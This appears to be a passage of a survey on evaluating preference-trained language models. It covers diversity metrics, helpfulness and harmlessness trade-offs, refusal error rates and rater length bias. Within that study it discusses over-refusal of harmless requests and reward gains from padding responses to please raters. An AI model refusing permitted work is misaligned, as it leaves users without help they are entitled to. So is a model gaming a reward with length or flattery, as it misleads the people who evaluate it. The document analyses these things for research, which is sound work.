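Answers can differ in wording, in content or in both. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) illustrates this with replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really," which differ in content. Another includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull," which give much the same answer in different words.

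### How the automatic measures work

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of such sequences. If a set contains 12 words and 7 of them are different, Distinct-1 is 0.58. Researchers can use the formula to measure variety among several answers to one prompt or among single answers to many prompts.

The ratio falls as the text gets longer, because writers reuse more words. A program that picks each word at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 produces about 394 different words in a 500-word text, for a Distinct-1 of 0.79. In 2,000 words it produces about 865, for a Distinct-1 of 0.43, although the program hasn't changed. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists used the same ratio to study children's speech in the 1940s and found that it dropped as a child spoke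 more.

Liu and colleagues propose a length-adjusted version, called Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD):

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of different words, $C$ is the total number of words and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different words a text of length $C$ would contain, on average, if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. For the artificial source, EAD is about 1 at both lengths. Real words are not equally likely, so the correction is approximate, and EAD still fell with length on Twitter posts.

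Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. For $k$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_k$, researchers average the similarity of every pair and subtract it from 1:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

Entailment-based measures use a model that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers can count two answers as different only if they contradict each other, or more broadly if neither implies the other. The choice matters for open-ended requests. Recommending a visit to Lisbon neither implies nor contradicts recommending a visit to Oslo, so only the broader rule counts the two answers as different. Janiak and colleagues used entailment instead of contradiction because they found it more intuitive.

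These invented pairs show how the measures can disagree. The Distinct-1 scores are exact, while the other columns describe what such models would typically produce:

| Two answers | Distinct-1 | Embedding distance | Entailment-based diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the tablets with food." "Do not take the tablets with food." | 0.58 | Small, because the topic and most of the words match | High, because the answers contradict each other |
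| "Take the tablets with food." "Swallow these pills during a meal." | 1.00 | Small, because the meanings match | Low, because each answer implies the other |

Distinct-1 ranks the paraphrases as more diverse than the contradiction. The length adjustment changes almost nothing here, because a 12-word text would contain very few repeated words by chance.

### Did A-LoL produce the most diverse responses?

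The abstract of the A-LoL paper reports that its models "achieve the highest diversity" on HH-RLHF and then mentions human ratings in the same sentence. The raters judged only safety and helpfulness. The diversity claim rests on Distinct-1, Distinct-2 and Distinct-3, which Baheti and colleagues averaged over three training runs. The last column below multiplies Distinct-1 by the average length:

| Source of responses | Average length in tokens | Distinct-1 | Distinct-3 | Different words per response (rough) |
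|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored "good" responses | 46.7 | .099 | .773 | 4.6 |
| Reference model | 51.1 | .067 | .404 | 3.4 |
| R-LoL | 38.6 | .095 | .640 | 3.7 |
| A-LoL | 42.3 | .094 | .657 | 4.0 |
| A-LoL seq. | 40.1 | .105 | .727 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 66.7 | .065 | .503 | 4.3 |
| PPO | 16.9 | .123 | .546 | 2.1 |

These Distinct-1 scores must come from pooled responses, because a single 40-word response with a score of .105 would contain only four different words. They measure variety across prompts but not among responses to the same prompt, because each model generated one response per prompt with greedy decoding, which always produces the same response.

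PPO had the highest Distinct-1, probably because its responses were so short. A-LoL seq. had the highest Distinct-2 and Distinct-3 among the trained models, but the stored responses scored higher on both.

Length explains part of A-LoL seq.'s lead over DPO. The rough calculation gives 4.2 different words for each A-LoL seq. response and 4.3 for each DPO response, so the two sets of responses had vocabularies of about the same size. DPO's responses contained two-thirds more text, which lowered its ratio. Raw counts instead favor longer responses, which have more room for new words, so the calculation doesn't show that the two methods were equally diverse.

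EAD wouldn't settle the question either. If the researchers pooled all 8,207 test responses, the A-LoL seq. pool had about 329,000 tokens and the DPO pool about 547,000. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used, the expected number of different words is almost the whole vocabulary in both cases, so dividing by it amounts to comparing raw counts of different words. A fairer test would compare samples with the same number of words from each model's responses.

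A-LoL seq. also produced more diverse responses than methods with responses of similar length, and length can't explain that difference. R-LoL, which weights responses by reward instead of advantage, produced slightly shorter responses but had a Distinct-3 of .640, compared with .727 for A-LoL seq. In the Reddit experiment, after training on upvoted replies, A-LoL seq. scored .707 and supervised fine-tuning .626, with average lengths of 15.9 and 15.2. However, the reward in that experiment included a score for distinctive words, so the training partly rewarded variety.

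DPO's score is also low because some of its responses loop. A response that repeats one sentence up to the length limit lowers Distinct-n even if it is unlike every other response in the pool, so the score combines repetition within responses with similarity between them. DPO's Distinct-3 was still higher than the reference model's, even though DPO's responses were longer, so these figures don't indicate that DPO made responses less diverse than those of the model it started from.

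### Asking people to rate a whole set

People can judge diversity if they see several answers together. To test how well they do this, Tevet and Berant had crowdworkers write 100 sets of answers for each of three tasks. Each set had five answers that differed in content. The workers then rephrased one answer from each set five times, which produced another 100 sets per task with varied wording but the same content. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

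The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the kind of set, where 0 means no relationship:

| Score | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | .85 | .63 | .78 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | .77 | .59 | .68 |
| Distinct-n, averaged over n = 1 to 5 | .57 | .34 | .33 |

With the best cut-off for each score, human ratings identified the kind of set 95%, 81% and 89% of the time, and distinct-n did so 77%, 67% and 68% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each human score is the average of ten ratings, so one person's rating would be less reliable.

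In a different test, a model wrote the answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and Distinct-n tracked temperature better than human ratings did. Its correlation with temperature was between .76 and .91, compared with .69 to .81 for the human ratings. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes wording and has less effect on content. In fine-tuning studies, a policy can therefore get a higher Distinct-n score from a higher temperature without offering users more ideas.

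In Tevet and Berant's pilot tests, workers gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor answers. Tevet and Berant therefore had workers rate the quality of one answer first and told them to ignore quality when they rated diversity. Workers also wrote their own answer beforehand, to make sure they had read the prompt. Sets of more than ten answers were too hard to judge. Rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of every pair and cost about a third as much.

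The human evidence for EAD is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared ten dialogue methods on two datasets and asked crowdworkers to score sets of 15 responses, more than Tevet and Berant's workers could handle comfortably. The rank correlation with human scores was .42 for Distinct-1 and .62 for EAD on one dataset, and .62 and .65 on the other. With only ten methods, a correlation of .62 has a 95% interval from about zero to .90. Liu and colleagues also removed workers whose scores differed too much from the average, so the remaining scores probably agree more than ordinary ratings would.

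### Asking people which answers are equivalent

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this rule.

The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% and the appendix as 71%. The team then used the classifier to sort ten answers from each model into groups of equivalent answers, and took the number of groups as the diversity score.

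Each prompt, such as a request for a riddle or for a capital city in Africa, allowed several good answers. In ten attempts, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers, Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0, and Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, gave 6.7. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five published examples. The classifier's errors make the exact counts uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2.0 to 6.7.

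Variety alone is a poor goal, since a model could achieve it by writing nonsense. NoveltyBench therefore has a second score, which gives each new answer credit for its quality and gives repeated answers nothing. It also assumes that a user has an 80% chance of asking for another answer each time:

$$U = \frac{q_1 + 0.8\,q_2 + 0.8^2\,q_3 + \dots + 0.8^9\,q_{10}}{1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^9}.$$

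Here $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$. A reward model rates quality from 1 to 10, but an answer that repeats an earlier one gets 0. Ten copies of an answer with a quality of 8 score about 1.8, while ten different answers with a quality of 5 score 5. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3, despite giving more than twice as many different answers.

For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more diverse than those of most of the models, and a broader group would probably have varied more, since all eight worked at the same institution. Three models roughly matched the researchers' diversity when earlier answers were kept in the conversation and the model was asked for a different one each time. Telling the models to give unique answers helped only slightly.

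In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similar repetition on a larger scale. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average embedding similarity between answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models also resembled one another, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

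Those similarities are hard to interpret without a human baseline. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same request share a topic, so they would be somewhat more similar anyway. The study collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item, but the judgements covered quality and preference, not diversity. On open-ended requests, people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. A policy that always gives the majority's favourite could therefore win most votes while leaving out answers that many people would prefer.

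### Online and offline training compared

A 2023 comparison by Robert Kirk and six co-authors contributed much to the belief that reinforcement learning reduces diversity. As Janiak and colleagues summarize it, models trained with PPO performed better on unfamiliar prompts than supervised models did, but produced less diverse output. The result concerns PPO and supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether offline preference training would have preserved more diversity.

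Supervised training can affect diversity too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished responses, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. How much diversity a method appears to lose can therefore depend on the starting model and the measure used.

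Janiak and colleagues also measured diversity in their 2026 comparison of PPO with three offline methods. Each policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, so the test covered variety within prompts. These are averages over four sets of ordinary prompts, at a temperature of 1:

| Method | Embedding distance | Entailment-based diversity | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | .28 | .74 | .77 |
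| PPO | .28 | .76 | .77 |
| DPO | .26 | .74 | .78 |
| KTO | .24 | .74 | .78 |
| ORPO | .29 | .75 | .80 |

PPO was about as diverse as the supervised model and no less diverse than DPO overall. The paper says every method except ORPO reduced embedding distance, but PPO's was higher than the supervised model's in its figures for two of the four sets. KTO had the lowest embedding distance and one of the higher EAD scores, so the ranking depends on the measure. The paper describes its overall diversity score as an average of all three measures, but the published scores match the average of embedding distance and EAD alone.

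PPO may have kept its variety because the team limited its drift. They tuned the penalty to hold the KL divergence below 6, after seeing false refusals rise steeply at higher values. A PPO run with more drift might lose more diversity.

Temperature affected diversity much more than the training method did. On prompts like those in the training data, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the overall scores from .14–.16 to .46–.49. At either temperature, the methods differed by less than .03. Human raters did not check any of these scores, so it is unclear whether users would notice the differences between methods.

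### Do raters prefer familiar answers?

Part of the problem may come from the preference labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people systematically favour text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite established findings in cognitive psychology and report that the bias also appears in preference datasets. A convincing test has to compare responses of similar quality, since familiar wording may also be clearer or more accurate.

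A small bias of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose that the reward reflects a response's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, which is $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

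If the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the best policy without the bonus keeps those probabilities. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69% to 31%. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is still 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the more familiar answer gets 92%. PPO and DPO share this objective, so the bias could narrow the output of both online and offline policies.

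The objective can also reduce diversity without biased raters. *KL Regularized RL is designed to mode collapse*, a set of notes on a 2025 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, argues that the correct solution to the objective has less variety, so the loss is not a failure of training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one response scores half a point higher than another, the solution makes the ratio of its probability to the other's about 148 times what it was under the reference model. Biased raters and the objective can both reduce diversity, because a small $\beta$ magnifies any difference in reward, whether it comes from quality or from familiarity.

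Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several answers and their probabilities and needs no training. A plain request for a full list may work just as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both prompts on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. These results suggest that many alternatives remain available after fine-tuning, even if a model rarely produces them when asked for one answer at a time.

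### When variety is useful and when it is inconsistency

Variety is useful when a prompt has several good answers and someone can choose among them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives as examples creative writing, automated research and mathematical proof, where repeated attempts help only if they follow different lines of reasoning. Online training also needs variety, because the policy learns from its own responses. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of the same name, warns that improvement stalls once those responses become versions of the same solution.

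For other prompts, the answer should not change. A user who asks twice about a safe dose should get the same dose both times, though the wording can differ. Safety tests with one response per prompt can miss such inconsistency. If a policy refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, assuming the attempts are independent. An embedding or entailment measure would rate this mixture of refusals and harmful answers as more diverse than consistent refusals.

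Many requests fall between these cases. A person who is repeatedly asked to name the best car would probably give the same answer each time, while a group would name several cars. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues do not settle whether a model should imitate the individual or the group, and call for studies of how much variety users want from different kinds of prompt.

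## How are helpfulness and harmlessness weighed against each other?

Raters who judge only safety will like a policy that refuses every dangerous request, but raters who judge only helpfulness may prefer one that answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A response that refuses and mentions the legal risks is more harmless, but a full, well-organized answer is more helpful.

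### How strong is the conflict?

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022 by training preference models on different mixtures of their data. The mixtures ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each. Models trained on only one quality picked the wrong response in test pairs for the other much more often than chance. This is probably because the response that complies with a red-teaming request looks helpful and is usually the more harmful of the two.

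Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both qualities, and large models did so more easily. Giving harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

Some of the conflict came from how Bai and colleagues collected their data. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score well on red-teaming prompts, while helpfulness took more skill to learn. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request. Such a reply might explain the danger and try to dissuade the user, as what the team called a "hostage negotiator" would.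 Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

In *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of the same responses, and the helpfulness reward did not correlate significantly with the safety label. More helpful responses were not generally less safe, though the two qualities can conflict on particular prompts.

### How the test design picks the winner

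Researchers can ask raters a single question, such as which response is more helpful and safe. Each rater then decides how much safety is worth, and the result also depends on the mix of prompts. In this invented example, a cautious model beats an eager one on 70% of harmful prompts and 40% of ordinary ones:

| Share of harmful prompts | Cautious model's win rate | Eager model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
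| 10% | 43% | 57% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |

The models swap places between 25% and 50%, although neither has changed. They would tie if a third of the prompts were harmful.

The same thing can happen with published scores. In Baheti and colleagues' main experiment, DPO had a higher average reward than A-LoL KL (58.6 to 57.9). Judging by the averages, about 27% of the test prompts came from the harmlessness part, where A-LoL KL did better. With an even split, A-LoL KL would have led (60.4 to 59.3). Both gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, but which method ranked higher depended on how many red-teaming prompts the dataset happened to contain.

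Researchers can avoid this problem by rating safety only on red-teaming prompts and helpfulness only on ordinary ones, as long as they report the two results separately. Baheti and colleagues did this in their human study. However, raters in such a study don't record whether a safe reply to a red-teaming prompt was useful, or whether a helpful answer to an ordinary question contained something dangerous. A model can therefore refuse every red-teaming prompt without lowering its scores.

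Judging both qualities on every response would expose that model, though it takes twice as many judgements.

### Safe RLHF's separate ratings

Dai and colleagues used separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness for both training and evaluation. As in *BeaverTails*, their annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe and ranked responses by each quality. An annotation company supplied the workers. About 200 candidates took a test, and the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers were selected.

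Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels themselves and approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

The team then trained two models on these labels. A reward model $R$ scored helpfulness, and a cost model $C$ scored harm, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. The policy's goal was

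$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le \tau.$$

PPO maximized a combination of reward and cost, with a multiplier $\lambda$ setting the weight on cost. The training program raised $\lambda$ when the average cost was above the limit $\tau$ and lowered it when the average was below. Once a policy was safe enough, training could therefore focus on making it more helpful.

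Dai and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B, in three rounds with new data each time. The final model was called Beaver-v3. People and GPT-4 compared the models' responses to the same prompts, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The win rates below are the ones that the Elo gains imply:

| Judge | Helpfulness gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
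|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +364 Elo | 89% | +238 Elo | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +245 Elo | 80% | +268 Elo | 82% |

Crowdworkers also marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful and only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of votes behind the Elo scores, but the gains are large and appear in both judges' results. The crowdworkers came from the workforce that had labelled the training data, so they were not an independent check.

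These ratings show that a model can become more helpful and more harmless at the same time. They are of little use for comparing online and offline training, because every version of Beaver was trained online with PPO and the table compares it with the model it started from.

The evidence for the adjustable multiplier is weaker, because it comes only from GPT-4's evaluations. Dai and colleagues also trained policies on $R - \nu C$, with the weight $\nu$ fixed at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

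The constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still produce dangerous responses. In the second and third rounds the limit was −3. A policy that gave nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +10 would pass, with an average of −3.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a method that meets it with high probability. That guarantee still depends on how accurately the cost model measures harm.

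### DPO and PPO on the same safety data

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in 2024 on the dataset from the Safe RLHF project. DPO needs one label per pair of responses, so they merged the helpfulness and safety rankings into one. They labelled the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model Dai and colleagues released. The Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models produced all the scores, and no people rated the responses.

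| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.12 | 52.1% |
| DPO | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |

Iterative DPO came first on safety by 0.4 percentage points, but PPO scored 4.65 points higher on helpfulness, which is a large gap on a Bradley-Terry scale. The pattern was the same with a Llama 1 model. Iterative DPO was 100% safe and scored −2.79 on helpfulness, while PPO was 98.6% safe and scored +0.66.

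Ordinary DPO scored low on helpfulness partly because of how Xu and colleagues filtered its training data. They removed every pair whose two responses had the same safety label. Each remaining pair had a safe response that was preferred to an unsafe one, so no pair taught the policy which of two safe responses was more helpful. When they removed only the pairs with two unsafe responses, DPO scored +2.46 for helpfulness, higher than PPO in the table, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe. This DPO model had also received extra supervised training on safe responses. With that same training, PPO did better on both measures, scoring +4.47 for helpfulness with 99.6% of its responses safe, according to the scoring models.

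The scoring models were not used in training, but they learned from the same project's labels, so they could make the same mistakes as the reward models that guided PPO and iterative DPO. A human study would be needed to check whether people see such a large difference in helpfulness.

### Two kinds of refusal error

A safety rate of 99.9% doesn't reveal how often a policy refuses harmless requests. For that, researchers need two error rates, each measured on its own kind of prompt:

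$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts refused}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}, \qquad \text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts answered}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}.$$

A model that refuses everything has a false acceptance rate of 0% and a false refusal rate of 100%. Janiak and colleagues reported both rates in their 2026 comparison, which relied on a model judge. These are the results at a low temperature:

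| Method | False refusals on 805 general prompts | False acceptances on 700 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.2% | 57.9% |
| PPO | 0.9% | 18.0% |
| DPO | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| KTO | 0.8% | 31.2% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 39.0% |

DPO accepted the fewest harmful requests but refused the most harmless ones, although its false refusal rate of 2.2% amounts to only about 18 prompts. At a temperature of 1, PPO's false refusal rate rose to 5.2% while DPO's stayed at 2.2%, so PPO then refused more harmless requests than DPO.

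All the false refusal rates in the table are low, probably because ordinary requests seldom look dangerous. Even a model that merely reacts to alarming words would rarely refuse them. Detecting such a model requires harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill time at an airport. The safe prompts in XSTest, which Chehbouni and colleagues used in their audit, are of this kind.

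*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports compliance with harmless prompts alongside compliance with harmful ones, and adds precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines them. If precision means the share of a model's answers that went to harmless prompts, it can change with the mix of prompts even when the model's behavior doesn't. A model that answers 90% of harmless prompts and 10% of harmful ones would have a precision of 90% if the two kinds were equally common, and 96% if only a quarter of the prompts were harmful.

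Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. The judge in *ALTSTEER* (2026) must classify a response as a full refusal if it offers only alternatives, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Janiak and colleagues give credit for alternatives in their proactivity score when the request is harmful. A model that learns to offer more alternatives could therefore improve its proactivity score without changing its refusal rate under *ALTSTEER*.

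### Safe answers that are still useful

Developers have increasingly tried to replace bare refusals with answers that help as far as safety allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request sounded technical, but refused to give the same information when the request sounded more suspicious. In the new training, OpenAI judged the response instead of the user's apparent intent, and the reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A response could score high on helpfulness by doing the task or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives.

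This invented example compares the product with an average and with a strict rule that rejects anything short of full safety:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Rejected |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full answer with a mild violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Rejected |

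The dangerous answer's average score is almost as high as the refusal's, but its product is zero. The mild violation still has a higher product than the safe partial answer, so ranking by product doesn't always put the safer answer first.

OpenAI tested the approach on 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each pair of responses. They rated each response's safety from 0 to 3, chose the more helpful one, and then chose the one that better balanced safety and helpfulness. They used their own judgement of safety and did not see OpenAI's policy.

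| Comparison | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| New training against refusal training, otherwise the same | 90% against 87% | 53% against 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 90% against 85% | 56% against 32% |

Reviewers also preferred the new approach on balance in both comparisons. The first row is better evidence for the training method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides how they were trained. Both models in that row were trained with reinforcement learning, so the study compares two rewards rather than online and offline training.

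OpenAI's automatic graders measured a gain of more than one point in helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives hard refusals the lowest score. The graders also scored helpfulness only on safe responses, so each model's average covers a different set of responses. The human comparisons are more convincing because reviewers judged both models' responses to every prompt.

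In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine having a harmless or malicious motive, then collected 3,840 of their ratings of prewritten responses, including different kinds of refusal. Partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on, was the best-liked alternative to a full answer. It lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

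Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive, so user satisfaction can't replace a separate safety rating. How a model withholds information also matters. Zheng and colleagues' partial answers were deliberately vague and did not say that anything was missing, while OpenAI's example openly declines part of the request. A user might prefer the vague version and be misled by it.

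*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task and found that even abstract answers could be unsafe. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across the versions, a problem that separate averages for harmless and harmful prompts would hide.

### Offline training for both aims

Partial answers may be hard to learn from existing reward signals. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, and these often ranked partial compliance lowest among the kinds of refusal. A policy trained on such models' labels offline, or on their scores online, could learn the bare refusals that users like least.

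Some offline methods are designed for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that uses supervised learning to train models toward Safe RLHF's constrained goal. Neither Dai and colleagues nor the OpenAI team included an offline method in their human studies, so their ratings can't show whether SafeDPO matches the online approach.

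Which response pairs are in the dataset probably matters as much as the loss function. If safety is ranked ahead of helpfulness, only pairs in which both responses are safe can teach a policy to prefer a useful partial answer to a bare refusal. Xu and colleagues raised DPO's safety rate from 80.8% to 95.8% by removing these pairs.

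## Do the ratings measure helpfulness and harmlessness?

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately makes a study easier to interpret, but raters can still give wrong answers. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

Raters can miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers whether responses contained factual errors, and the workers agreed well with one another. In a follow-up experiment, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4% of ordinary responses, but the researchers checked a sample themselves and found errors in 20%.

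Invalid ratings can still rank two training methods correctly. If raters overlook the same share of both policies' mistakes, the measured gap shrinks, but the better policy usually still scores higher. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when one method produces more of something that raters misjudge, such as padding or flattery.

### Length and formatting

Because raters and reward models often favour longer responses, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of PPO's apparent improvement came from length. They trained LLaMA-7B models on three helpfulness datasets, sorted the responses into bands 20 tokens wide, and compared the rewards within each band. The last column shows how much of PPO's total reward gain remained among responses of similar length:

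| Dataset | Tokens before training | Tokens after DPO | Tokens after PPO | PPO's gain at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 100 | 164 | 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 203 | 248 | 257 | 53% |
| Assistant conversations (RLCD) | 59 | 68 | 94 | 27% |

On the general questions, almost all of the gain came from longer responses. The team then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO.

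A panel of prompted OpenAI models replaced human raters in this test, with 500 prompts per dataset, so the win rates may partly reflect those models' bias toward longer responses. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. The longest of the starting model's eight responses to each general question averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while responses from the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

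PPO lengthened responses more than DPO did on all three datasets, so a judge biased towards longer responses would have favoured PPO, the online method. In Baheti and colleagues' study, the same bias would have favoured DPO, whose responses were about four times as long as PPO's. Which method the bias favours depends on the particular models, and readers need the average response lengths to work it out.

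Harmlessness is different, because a short refusal is usually harmless. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. It tended to give lower scores to longer responses, and PPO training against it did not make responses longer.

Public leaderboards now try to remove the effect of style statistically. Arena has shown style-adjusted rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The method adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

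$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two responses in a feature such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's estimated association with votes.

Suppose an online policy beats an offline one 60% of the time, and its responses are typically one standard deviation longer. Adjusting for length with Arena's published 2024 coefficient of about 0.25 would reduce the win rate to 54%. *RSI Arena* estimated a coefficient of 0.17 in one stage of its own voting and 0.39 in another, which would give 56% and 50%. The adjusted result can therefore range from a modest lead to a tie, depending on which votes are used to estimate the coefficient.

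It is also unclear whether researchers should adjust for length at all. If online training led the policy to give fuller explanations, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare models. With other features held constant, a response's odds of winning were 11% higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in bold text, 8% higher for the same increase in length, and 17% higher for the same increase in vocabulary variety. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

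They then compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would mean the same order:

| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | .72 | .70 | .64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | .75 | .74 | .66 |
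| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | .70 | .66 | .53 |

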